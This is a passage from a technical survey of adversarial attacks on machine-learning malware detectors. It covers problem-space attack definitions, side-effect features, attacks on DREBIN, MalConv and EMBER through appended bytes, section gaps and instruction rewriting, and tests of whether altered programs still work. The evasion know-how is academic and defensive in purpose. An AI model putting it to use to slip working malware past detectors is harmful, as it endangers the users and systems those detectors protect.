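Another 19.1% did not answer. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few companies set their limit in that range. These attacks would still work where the limit is higher or absent, so more than a quarter of the systems allow enough queries for at least some of them. An attack that needs as few queries as drawing random lines on digits would often stay within even the lowest limit.

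The survey measures opportunities for attack, and a vulnerable system may never be attacked. There is still little evidence of actual attacks. Grosse and co-workers could collect only 32 AI security incidents for the database in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. Many of these resulted from a failure to follow good security and privacy practice. Published reports left out so much about the companies and their systems that the attackers' motives were often impossible to study.

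### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent research still considers how close an attack stays to the original input. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) judges attacks on images by whether a person would notice them, whether they can be detected automatically, and whether they survive image compression. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) defines adversarial examples by their closeness to the original input and tests them on MNIST and on a spam classifier.

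*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see or query the model. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more realistic. The paper takes its claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds no new evidence of what intruders do.

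The best counterexample comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) agree that real gradient attacks are very rare and that attackers usually have easier options. But they describe a case in which a gradient attack was easier. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to help identify each attachment's type and send it to a scanner that specialises in that type. An attacker who fools Magika can get a file sent to the wrong scanner, which is easier than fooling the right one.

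Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights, so an outsider had white-box access to one part of a closed system. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Google's permission, the team also showed that a file altered this way could get through Gmail's whole detection system.

The attacker's changes were small but did not have to be. Nasr and colleagues count the altered bytes to gauge how hard the attack is and to compare defences. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time against the improved model that Google has since put into Gmail.

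## Real objects and their feature vectors

Nasr and colleagues fooled Gmail's file-type model by changing a few bytes of a file. Many malware detectors receive a summary of the file instead of its bytes. For an Android app, the summary might list the permissions the app requests and the web addresses in its code. An attacker can change the summary only by editing the app, because the detector's own software computes the summary from it.

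Researchers call an attack on the feature vector a feature-space attack, and an attack on the file a problem-space attack. By 2019 they had tried problem-space attacks on PDFs, Windows programs, Android apps and source code, but had no agreed way to compare them. Pierazzi and colleagues proposed a common definition, and later papers on malware often start from it.

### The feature mapping and its inverse

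The problem space Z is the set of real objects of some kind, such as all Android apps. The feature space X is the set of vectors that the model can receive. The feature mapping is the function

φ: Z → X,

so a file z has the feature vector x = φ(z). Going from a file to its vector is easy, because the detector does it every time it checks a file. Going back is much harder. A feature-space attack ends with a vector x + δ, and the attacker then needs a file z′ for which φ(z′) = x + δ. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem.

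*Tarallo* (2025), a paper on malware detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, notes that φ, the mapping from programs to feature vectors, is generally not surjective, so some vectors match no executable. Quiring (2021) gives an example in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, a thesis on programs that guess who wrote a piece of source code. One feature might record how deeply a function call sits in the syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest inside each other. If the language requires every call to sit inside a function, the depth can never be 1, but an attack that changes the vector directly could still set it to 1.

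Many such files may also exist, because feature extraction from real programs is often lossy, as *REPLICANT* (2026) notes. If a malicious file and a harmless one have the same vector, no classifier that relies on those features can label both correctly. The correct label is a property of the object, so the vector alone may not determine it.

Gradients don't solve the inverse problem either. A detector may parse a file and record whether certain items appear in it, and these steps have no useful gradient. An attacker can compute how the score changes with each feature but can't trace the gradient back to the file itself. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) write in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that this is why almost all attacks on program files are black-box and why the fast gradient sign method can't be used on such files directly.

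Images are much easier to work with. If the features are the pixels, an attacker can write the changed numbers back into an image file, so Gimenez and colleagues call feature extraction in computer vision reversible. Pierazzi and colleagues take the features to be a representation inside the network, so they classify feature extraction as differentiable but not invertible. Under both definitions, the gradient can be computed with respect to the pixels.

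Even an image usually differs from the model's input, because most systems shrink a picture before classifying it. Quiring studied attacks that exploit this step, so that the small picture the model receives differs from the large one people see. These attacks depend on the scaling method and work regardless of the model or its training data.

### Four constraints on the attacker

A transformation T turns one object into another, and an attacker can apply several in a row. Below, T stands for the whole sequence and T(z) for the altered object. Pierazzi and colleagues place four constraints on it:

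- **Available transformations.** T may use only changes that the attacker is able to make. For example, someone without a program's source code may be able to add to the program but not rewrite it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do its job. In symbols, τ(T(z)) = τ(z) for every test τ in a set of automated tests.
- **Plausibility.** The altered object must look genuine to a person who inspects it, so π(T(z)) = 1 for every manual check π, where 1 means a pass.
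- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any cleaning that the defender is likely to do. In symbols, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A, such as noise removal for audio or the removal of unused code for programs.

These four problem-space constraints make up Γ, and T(z) ⊨ Γ means that the altered object satisfies all of them. They also restrict the feature vector, and Pierazzi and colleagues call those restrictions Ω. For instance, if an attacker can only add components to an app, a yes-or-no feature can go from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. Other parts of Γ, such as the requirement that the app still starts, may be impossible to express as a rule about vectors.

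None of the four constraints involves distance, though some attackers must keep their changes small. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fake email from a bank. The attacker may alter the bank's logo so that a spam filter fails to recognise it, but the logo must still look right to the customer.

The requirement to preserve semantics is hard to check because no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way. For example, one program might print 1 and stop, while another first runs a long calculation, ignores the result and then prints 1. They behave the same way only if the calculation ends. A general test for equivalence could therefore determine whether any calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. Some changes can still be provably safe, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs. For other changes, researchers have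 to rely on tests, which is why the definition refers to a set of tests instead of to behaviour itself.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) report in *DroidBreaker* that many studies of Android malware checked only that the altered app installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background without any visible effect, so an app can pass such a test after losing the behaviour that made it malicious. Scano and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated its success rates. Their own test runs the original and the altered app and compares their logs and calls to the Android system. This is much better evidence, but it can reveal only differences in behaviour that the test run triggers.

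The preprocessing constraint, as written, is too strict for images. JPEG compression changes the pixel values of almost every photograph, including those nobody has tampered with. Hardly any altered image could therefore satisfy A(T(z)) = T(z), even if it fooled the model both before and after compression. The attacker only needs the model to still give the wrong answer for A(T(z)). Quiring's notation comes closer to this by writing the whole classifier as f(φ(ρ(z))), where ρ is the preprocessing, so an attack succeeds only if it works on the preprocessed object.

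The constraint sensibly discounts attacks that a defender could stop with a trivial fix. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a PDF detector that relied on whether a file contained font objects, a feature that is easy for an attacker to exploit and for a defender to remove. The expanded journal version of their paper, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), replaces robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts", where an artefact is a trace that the alteration leaves behind.

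### Side-effect features

To keep an object valid, an attacker often has to change more than they wanted to. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting extra changes in the vector side-effect features and write them as η. The altered file then has the vector

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change that the attacker wanted.

In an example from Quiring, a function called foo calls itself once, so its name appears twice in the source code. If only the definition is renamed to bar, the program still calls a function that no longer exists and won't compile, so both occurrences have to change. The count for "foo" then falls from 2 to 0 and the count for "bar" rises from 0 to 2, so no correct renaming can produce a vector with one of each. Side effects also arise when several features describe the same piece of code. For example, deleting a variable declaration changes both the word counts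 and the syntax tree.

A made-up malware detector shows how side effects can defeat an attack. It adds up the weights of the features in a file and labels the file malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious file scores +1.0. The attacker wants to add a feature that is common in harmless software and has a weight of −1.4, but the code that carries this feature needs a permission that the file doesn't yet request, and the permission has a weight of +0.6. With both added, the file scores +0.2, so the detector still labels it malicious.

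| | Benign feature (−1.4) | Permission (+0.6) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | No | No | +1.0 | Malicious |
| Vector the attacker wants | Yes | No | −0.4 | Benign |
| File the attacker can make | Yes | Yes | +0.2 | Malicious |

The feature-space attack succeeds in theory, but no real file can have the feature vector in the second row. The real file scores +0.2, and the detector catches it.

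Side effects depend on the file as well as on the change. Suppose a second malicious file also scores +1.0 but already requests the permission. The same code adds only the benign feature, so the score falls to −0.4 and the file evades detection. Side effects can also help the attacker. If the code needed a component with a weight of −0.2 instead of the permission, the first file would score −0.6, lower than the −0.4 the attacker had planned.

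The attacker's task is now an optimisation over transformations. Let g be a score that is negative when the model gives the label that the attacker wants. The problem is to

minimise over T: g(φ(T(z))) = g(x + δ + η), subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ.

In the norm-bounded problem, the attacker had the same goal but solved for δ, and projected gradient descent could enforce the limits on δ with a simple formula. Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to the projection step in such methods, because side effects move the attacker's ideal vector to one that a valid file can have. But there is no formula for the set of valid files, and the attacker generally can't compute the side effects η exactly without making the file.

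The search can therefore start from the object or from its features. In a problem-driven search, the attacker tries changes to the object and learns from the results. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker works out which feature changes would lower the score most, then looks for valid changes to the object that come close to them. Side effects may cause a feature-space attack that only just crosses the threshold to fail, or to succeed by a wider margin. If the attacker has already found the lowest score that Ω allows, side effects can only leave that score unchanged or raise it.

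### Images, text and software compared

Pierazzi and colleagues described earlier attacks in several fields using the same terms. The table simplifies their comparison.

| | Images | Text | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mapping | Differentiable | Differentiable, if the model represents words as vectors | Usually not differentiable |
| Available changes | Any pixel, in whole steps from 0 to 255 | Characters or words | Additions or rewrites that leave a valid program |
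| Semantics | A norm limit | Similar characters or words | Tests, or changes designed to preserve behaviour |
| Plausibility | The same norm limit | Few edits, plus ratings by people | Resemblance to real software |
| Side effects | None | None | From none to many |

For images, a single norm limit is a proxy for both semantics and plausibility. An attacker can avoid side effects only with digital access to the pixels. In one attack on face recognition, researchers printed a pattern on glasses. They had to use printable colours and make them change smoothly so that the frames would look ordinary.

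An attacker can replace one word in a text without changing the others, so almost all the difficulty is in preserving the meaning, as in Morris and colleagues' study.

It is usually much easier to tell whether a program still works than whether a sentence still means the same thing, but it may be impossible to change one feature of a program without changing others. The extent of these side effects depends on the features. There are none when an attack adds unused bytes to a Windows program and the model reads the raw bytes, but they can be extensive when a detector records which components an app contains.

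### Two theorems

Pierazzi and colleagues use these definitions to prove one condition that every problem-space attack must meet and another that guarantees one.

The first theorem gives a necessary condition. If there is a transformation T with

T(z) ⊨ Γ and g(φ(T(z))) < 0,

then there is a perturbation δ with

δ ⊨ Ω and g(x + δ) < 0.

An attacker can make a valid file that evades the model only if some vector within the feature-space constraints also evades it. To prove this, take the evading file and let δ be the difference between its feature vector and the original file's. This δ evades the model because the file does, and it satisfies Ω because Ω follows from Γ. Researchers can use the theorem to rule out attacks quickly, since if no permitted vector evades the model, no valid file can.

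The last step of the proof works only if Ω permits the vector of every valid file. Suppose a researcher defines Ω more narrowly, so that only one feature may change. A malicious file scores +1.0, and the only two features that could lower its score have weights of −0.7 and −0.5. The best permitted vector therefore scores +0.3. But the code that adds the first feature always adds the second, so the modified file scores −0.2 and evades detection, even though the theorem seemed to rule out an attack.

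The theorem is sound, but its premise fails because the researcher chose a limit on the vector that doesn't follow from what the attacker can do. Norm budgets for malware usually have the same flaw. For example, a detector that withstands every change to ten features may still fail against an attacker who can add a component that changes fifty.

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A problem-space attack exists if some δ ⊨ Ω gives g(x + δ) < 0 and, in addition,

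for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The added condition is that every permitted vector is realisable. The attacker can then pick any evading vector and make a file that has it. Digital images come close to meeting this condition because each pixel can change independently. They don't meet it exactly, because image files normally store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and an attack may require fractional values. The made-up detector fails the condition because no valid change adds the benign feature without the permission.

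This condition is much stronger than an attack needs, since a single evading vector is enough if the attacker can produce a file that has it. Pierazzi and colleagues chose the stronger condition because an attacker may not know which change to the file would produce a particular vector. The theorem is therefore more useful as a description of an attacker's ideal situation than as a test of whether an attack exists. In their Android study, every attack that ran to completion succeeded, although side effects were common.

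An attacker who can set some features freely can therefore search among those and leave the rest alone. Suppose the first file could also gain two benign features with weights of −0.6 each and no side effects. Its score would fall from +1.0 to −0.2, and the attacker would not have to deal with the troublesome permission.

For most malware detectors, an evading vector exists, but the attacker can't set every feature at will. Neither theorem covers this case, so researchers have to make and test real files to learn whether an evading file exists.

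### A test on 170,000 Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues did this with apps from 2017 and 2018. They collected 152,632 benign apps and 17,625 malicious ones, which they labeled using VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs. An app counted as benign if no program flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out apps flagged by one to three programs.

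The attack targeted DREBIN, a linear support vector machine whose yes-or-no features record which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. It also targeted Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors but could only add material to an app, and the additions were meant to leave the app's behaviour unchanged.

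The team trained the detectors on a random 66% of the apps and took the malware to attack from the rest. They ignored the apps' dates because malware changes over time, and a detector trained on old apps might have missed newer ones even without an attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, detected 4,108. Sec-SVM missed 1,844 unaltered malicious apps, about three times as many as DREBIN. The team attacked only the apps that the detectors had caught.

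The altered app only had to score below the detector's threshold in the easier version of the attack, but it had to score as low as a typical benign app in the harder version.

| Detector | Required score | Attacks completed without a tool error | Completed apps that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Typical of benign apps | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
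| Sec-SVM | Typical of benign apps | 73.3% | 100% |

Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000. Cortellazzi and colleagues likewise report an average of a few minutes per app. They describe their data as 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018.

The 100% figure leaves out every app on which the team's software failed. If those count as failed attacks, the success rate is between 73.3% and 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool and see no obstacle in principle. But the failures were more common when the attack had to change more features, so the attack itself may be part of the cause. Scano and colleagues similarly argue that this kind of attack adds large amounts of unneeded code, which introduces many side-effect features and often prevents the altered app from being built.

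Scano and colleagues also question whether the altered apps still worked as malware. Pierazzi and colleagues designed the changes to preserve behaviour, but they checked only that the apps installed and started, and they acknowledged that this could not cover everything an app does. Using a stricter test of behaviour, Scano and colleagues still report high evasion rates against four detectors. The 2020 success rates may well be too high, but the basic finding that working malware can evade such detectors still stands.

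The study also shows that the ℓ0 norm can overstate a detector's robustness. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features than DREBIN did, so it was clearly more robust by that norm. But the apps that evaded Sec-SVM were much like those that evaded DREBIN in measures such as size and complexity, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. The attacker had to do less extra work than the number of changed features suggested, because a single addition can change many features at once.

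### Files that may have no evading variant

Every completed attack on DREBIN succeeded, but this need not be true of other detectors. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argues that some malicious files may have no evading variant at all. Let V(z) be the set of all variants of a malicious file z that still do its job, and let D be a detector. The evading variants are

E(z, D) = {z′ ∈ V(z) : D(z′) = benign}.

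If the detector recognises every working variant as malicious, this set is empty and no attack can succeed. Rullo points out that even if the set isn't empty, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every file and every detector.

The argument shows that the set of evading variants can be empty. It is empty for a detector that calls every file malicious, but such a detector is useless. For an accurate detector, whether the set is empty depends largely on what counts as a variant. V(z) includes complete rewrites of the program by someone who knows exactly what the detector looks for, and an ordinary detector is very unlikely to catch them all. The set of evading variants is much more likely to be empty if we count only the variants that a particular attacker can make.

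Rullo also tested eleven attack techniques against MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The test used 285 malicious Windows programs, five from each of 57 families. Techniques that used full knowledge of the model were limited to 15 attempts, and the others to 80. The best technique failed to find a variant that evaded MalConv for 3.5% of the programs, and the worst failed for 99%. All eleven failed for 1.7%, or about five programs.

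Those five programs may still have evading variants that the techniques could not find, or would have found only with more attempts. The figure could also be too low, because Rullo did not run the altered programs to check that they still worked. The experiment is better evidence of the limits of these techniques than of whether E(z, D) is ever empty.

Gimenez and colleagues give a case in which it provably is. They describe the attacker by a set M of available transformations, which may be used any number of times, and write P ≤ P′ if those transformations can turn program P into P′. Their proof needs two conditions:

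- No transformation in M can lower any feature, so P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
- The detector's score never falls when a feature rises.

It follows that if P ≤ P′, then P′ scores at least as high as P. If the detector catches P, it also catches everything the attacker can turn P into. Getting this guarantee in the made-up detector would mean removing the benign feature's weight of −1.4. The attacker's extra code would then raise the file's score from +1.0 to +1.6 because of the permission. The proof doesn't assume a budget, so it holds however much the attacker adds.

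The first condition rules out many common features. For example, a detector might measure the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value. If 20 of 100 bytes have that value, an attacker can lower the share from 20% to 10% by adding 100 bytes with other values. Gimenez and colleagues instead chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without a program's source code, such as the number of functions the program imports. An attacker who has the source code may be able to remove some of those imports, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

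The guarantee also covers only files that the detector initially catches. Pierazzi and colleagues, writing about an earlier detector of this kind, raised the possibility that an attacker could start with a benign app and add as little malicious code as possible. The app would start with a low score, and although each addition could only raise it, the score might stay below the threshold. They left the question for future work.

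## Executables: when the changed file must still run

Much of the research on adversarial malware concerns Windows programs. Windows accounted for about 87% of malware detections on desktop computers in 2025, according to *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors. An attacker who alters a malicious program needs the new file to run and do the same harm. Whether it does depends largely on which part of the file the attacker changes.

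### The layout of a Windows program

A program file is a sequence of bytes, each of which is a whole number from 0 to 255. Programmers often write bytes in base 16 with the prefix 0x, so that 0x10 means 16 and 0xFF means 255. Windows programs follow a format called Portable Executable (PE). Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, describe its parts in the order in which they appear:

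- The DOS header and stub are left over from an older Microsoft operating system. Current versions of Windows ignore nearly all of this part.
- The PE header and the "optional" header, which programs must in fact have, give the type of processor, the instructions for loading the file into memory, and the location of lists such as the imports. Imports are functions that the program borrows from Windows or from other files.
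- The section table gives each section's name, position and permissions.
- The sections hold the program's code and data.

When someone opens the program, a part of Windows called the loader reads the headers, copies the sections into memory and starts the code. Each section must begin at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, so the compiler fills any space left at the end of a section with zeros. If that number is 512 and the code takes up 1,300 bytes, the section occupies 1,536 bytes of the file and the last 236 do nothing. The loader also ignores any bytes after the last section. A file can therefore contain thousands of bytes that have no effect on the program, near others where one wrong value would stop it from starting.

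### What detectors receive

A static detector examines a file without running it, while a dynamic detector runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and monitors what it does. Most of the research described here is on attacks against static detectors, which receive either the file's raw bytes or a list of features computed from them.

MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, reads up to 2 MB of raw bytes. It works in four steps:

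1. It replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers, called an embedding, which it learned in training.
2. It divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each. A filter gives a high number if the window matches the pattern that the filter has learned.
3. It keeps each filter's highest response anywhere in the file and discards the rest.
4. It combines the 128 remaining numbers into a probability that the file is malicious.

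*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) traces a weakness of MalConv to the third step, which discards the position of each match. Suppose one filter's responses to three windows are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The filter passes on only the highest, 0.9. If an attacker adds a fourth window with a response of 1.3, the filter passes on 1.3 instead. The code that produced the 0.9 is still in the file but no longer affects this part of the calculation. At most 128 of the roughly 4,200 windows in a full-length file can influence the answer.

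EMBER, a public dataset from 2018, covers 1.1 million Windows files. Its standard version describes each file by 2,381 features, including its imports, its header and section properties, and how random its bytes look. The classifier released with EMBER is a large set of decision trees. The later EMBER2024 dataset covers more than 3 million files in six formats.

An attacker can calculate MalConv's gradient with respect to the embeddings, but not the bytes. The EMBER classifier has no useful gradient, so attackers usually treat it as a black box.

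### Why distance fails for bytes

Changing a pixel's brightness from 116 to 117 barely alters an image, but the same change to a byte in an executable can make the program do the opposite of what its author intended, because the byte's value is a code rather than a quantity. On the x86 processors in most Windows computers, 0x74 (116) can begin an instruction to jump to another part of the program if two values are equal, while 0x75 (117) can begin one to jump if they are not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change is 1/255, well within the usual image budget of 8/255.

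A much larger change can leave the result the same. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Makeover*, give the example of adding 16 to a number or, equivalently, subtracting −16 from it. The processor's codes for these are 0x83 0xC3 0x10 and 0x83 0xEB 0xF0. Their last bytes differ by 224, 28 times the image budget.

| Change to the file | Bytes changed (ℓ0) | Largest change (ℓ∞, out of 255) | Effect on the program |
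|---|---|---|---|
| 0x74 becomes 0x75 in a jump | 1 | 1 | The condition reverses |
| "Add 16" becomes "subtract −16" | 2 | 224 | Same sum |
| 10,000 bytes added after the last section | Up to 10,000 | Up to 255 | None, unless the program reads them |
| One byte inserted near the start | Most of the file | Up to 255 | Usually breaks it |

The last two rows raise a further problem because a norm can only compare lists of equal length. Researchers can pad the shorter file, but an insertion still shifts every byte after it. For example, inserting a 5 at the front of a file containing the bytes (10, 20, 30, 40) gives (5, 10, 20, 30, 40). Padding the original with a zero at the end gives (10, 20, 30, 40, 0), which differs from the new file at all five positions, even though the new file still contains the original bytes in the same order.

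Inserting one byte usually breaks the program because the headers then point to the wrong places. If the attacker inserts a suitable block of bytes and corrects the headers, the program can run as before, even though nearly every later position holds a different value. Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, handles this case better than a position-by-position comparison, and some defences offer guarantees in terms of it. But reversing a conditional jump can also count as a single edit, so edit distance doesn't show whether the program still works.

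The number of changed bytes is also a poor guide to how robust a detector is. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reduced successful attacks to the smallest changes that still worked. Every commercial antivirus product in the test missed some malicious files after a one-byte change, while the EMBER model did not fail after such small changes. Yet the machine-learning detectors were easier to evade overall. One antivirus product seemed to rely on a hash of the code section, a fingerprint that changes completely if any byte in the section does. The same one-byte change may have almost no effect on a classifier that adds up evidence from the whole file.

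### Adding features without removing any

An early adaptation of the image definition kept a budget but restricted which features the attacker could change. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) did this for Android apps. It required "equivalent functional behavior" where the image definition required that the image look the same. The data contained 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add features but not remove them, and could add them only to the app's manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests.

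The attacker could only add features, a rule meant to keep the app working, and could add at most 20, counted with the ℓ1 norm because the ℓ∞ norm cannot count changes to yes-or-no features. The limit was a rough test of plausibility, meant to keep the altered app's number of features ordinary. Malicious apps had 62 features on average, so an average one with 20 more would still fall below 83, the threshold for the top quarter.

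After the attack, each network missed between 50% and 84% of the malicious apps it had previously caught, according to the paper's text, but the results table includes rates as low as 35%. The rate depended on the network's design and on the share of malware in its training data. Networks with two layers of 200 neurons, the team's main example, missed 63% to 78% of the apps.

### Bytes that the program never reads

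Two papers from early 2018 attacked MalConv through parts of the file that do not affect the program. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018), the attacker can change only bytes appended to the end. The problem is to

minimise f(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ q,

where f(x) is the probability that the file is malicious, x₀ is the original and d counts the appended bytes that the attacker has set. This looks like a norm-bounded attack, but the count includes only places where any value is harmless. With 10,000 appended bytes, 60% of the 200 malicious files evaded the network. Random bytes had little effect.

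Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, added between 500 and 999 bytes to malicious files, at the end or in unused space between sections. They kept a norm budget but applied it to the embeddings instead of the bytes. About 99% of files evaded their detector. The same added bytes still worked when moved elsewhere in the file, and they worked in 75% of cases when copied into another malicious file. Both results are expected from a detector that discards position.

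A budget on embeddings is hard to enforce because only 256 points in the embedding space correspond to real bytes. In an example from Demetrio and colleagues, byte 0 has the embedding (1, 2) and byte 1 has (1, 5). An attack moves the first to (1, 4.5), which doesn't correspond to a byte, so the attacker has to round it to the nearest one, (1, 5). With a budget of 2.5, the attack's move is within the limit, but the finished file exceeds it because the two bytes are 3 apart. If the attack had moved only to (1, 3), rounding would have undone the change. These distances also come from the detector's training and are unrelated to what the processor does.

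Both studies used small training sets. Suciu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three versions of MalConv, which they call Mini, EMBER and Full. The training sets held about 8,600, 900,000 and 12.5 million files. They attacked 400 malicious files that the detector had caught, using a single gradient step to choose the appended bytes:

| Bytes appended | Mini | EMBER | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
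| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was the easiest to fool. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the Mini network had overfitted, and that a single gradient step works better on a network that has learned longer patterns. They do not claim that more data makes a detector weaker against every attack. Kolosnjaji and colleagues' multi-step method failed on every file in their tests, though Suciu and colleagues' version of MalConv marked the end of a file differently.

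Random bytes succeeded on 0% of files here, whereas Suciu and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 15% from the earlier paper. The detector in that paper missed about 15% of unaltered malware and was tested on randomly selected files, so some of the apparent successes may have been files it would have missed anyway.

The position of the changed bytes mattered as well as their number. On the EMBER version, changing an average of 291 bytes in the gaps between sections worked about as well as appending 500. The gaps lie next to real code, so the changed bytes share a window with bytes that already influence the model's output. But the gaps are small, and attacks using them succeeded at most 15% of the time on EMBER and 28% on Full.

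### A common form for file changes

By 2020 researchers had published many ways of changing a program, each with its own notation. Demetrio and colleagues put them into one form. Let h(z, t) be a function that takes a program z and settings t and returns a changed program. For appended bytes, t is simply the list of their values. The attacker's problem is to

minimise over t: L(f(φ(h(z, t))), y),

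where φ is the feature mapping, f the detector's score, y the label "benign" and L a loss that falls as the score approaches that label.

Pierazzi and colleagues had made preserved semantics one of four constraints on the finished file. Here it is part of the definition of h, which is assumed to return only working programs that behave like the original. The attacker can then search over t without testing each file, which saves a lot of time, but only if the assumption is correct.

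The formula sets no limit on distance. If an attacker has a reason to keep the file small, the formula can include a penalty, λC(t), where C counts the added bytes and λ is the penalty per byte. The attacker then weighs added size against evasion, much as the attacker in the spam studies of 2004 and 2005 weighed changes to a message.

Demetrio and colleagues also introduced three new changes that use the PE format's flexibility to make room near the start or in the middle of a file. The attacks could evade most of the detectors tested by altering about 2% of the input bytes. Every attack worked well on MalConv. A second network, which keeps information about position, was vulnerable mainly to changes that move the file's existing contents. The test used only 104 malicious files, so small differences between attacks mean little.

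### Changing the code itself

A defender can stop many of these attacks by deleting unused bytes before classifying a file. Lucas and colleagues therefore changed the instructions that the program runs. Their attacker could replace instructions with equivalent ones, reorder those that do not depend on each other, and move code to another part of the file. The changes had to preserve the program's inputs and outputs and the order of its system calls (requests to the operating system).

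Even replacing "add 16" with "subtract −16" can change how a program behaves. Both give the same sum, but they can leave different values in the processor's flags, which record details such as whether a calculation overflowed, and the next instruction may read those flags. Lucas and colleagues ruled out the replacement in such cases. They built on an existing tool for rewriting programs and had to fix serious bugs in it, including faulty checks on the order in which a program reads and writes memory.

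One study tested attacks on three neural networks that read raw bytes, using 100 malicious files for each. An attack on a file counted as successful if at least one of ten attempts fooled the network. Replacing and reordering instructions in place worked on at most 52% of files. Moving code worked on at least 92% of files for every network when files could grow by up to 1%, and failed on only one file when they could grow by up to 5%. Random changes of the same kinds worked on at most 4% of files, so success depended on which equivalent program the attack chose. The attacks also fooled some commercial antivirus products, in certain cases on 85% of the files.

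### How researchers checked that files still worked

These success rates count files that the detector labelled benign. They count successful attacks only if the files still worked, and the evidence for that varies:

| Study | Evidence that the altered file still worked |
|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Argument from design: new manifest entries should not interfere with the app |
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | Argument from design: the program does not use the appended bytes |
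| Kreuk and colleagues | The same argument, plus matching graphs of behaviour before and after |
| Suciu and colleagues | Argument from design: the bytes lie in gaps or after the last section |
| Demetrio and colleagues | Tests of each kind of change on a Windows 10 system, but not of every file |
| Lucas and colleagues | Changes designed to preserve behaviour, plus experiments to check them |

An argument that a change is harmless by design can be stronger than a test, because it covers everything the program might do, not just what it did in one run. But it holds only if the attacker's software has no bugs and the program doesn't use the changed bytes in some unexpected way. Demetrio and colleagues describe an earlier attack that added a new starting point to each program without running the modified programs. If Windows loaded a program at a different address, the new code could fail to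 find the original code, and the program would crash.

*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) argues that it is important to quarantine malware even if it does not run as intended. If "malicious" describes where a file came from and what its code was written to do, then a detector that misses a broken virus has made an error. A study of detectors' accuracy could therefore reasonably count broken files that evade detection, but a study of what attackers can achieve should exclude them, because a broken file is a failure for the attacker.

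### Semantic equivalence in recent definitions

Papers from 2026 make preserved behaviour part of the definition of success. *Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) targets classifiers that compare individual functions within programs, for instance to find known malicious code. The attacker disguises one function, the payload, as another. The attack succeeds if the changed payload keeps its original semantics and the classifier matches it with the function it imitates and no longer with the original. The attack met both classifier conditions more than 30% of the time against nearly all of the eight classifiers tested. The paper argues from the attack's design that the payload's semantics are preserved.

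*PhantomCall* defines an adversarial example as a changed program m* that the detector labels benign and that satisfies m* ~ m, where the symbol ~ means that m* keeps the original's malicious payload and its behaviour when it runs. Its best attacks evaded three detectors between 85% and 100% of the time. The paper then checks for equivalence in a sandbox:

1. Run the original program twice and the altered one once, and record the order in which each run calls Windows functions.
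2. Compare two recordings by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer recording.
3. Accept the altered program if its distance from the first original run is below a threshold. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the distances between the two original runs, taken over all the programs in the test.

For example, one run might call "open, read, send, close" and another "open, read, read, send, close". They differ by one insertion, so the distance is 1/5, or 0.2. The original is run twice because malware often behaves a little differently each time, even when unchanged.

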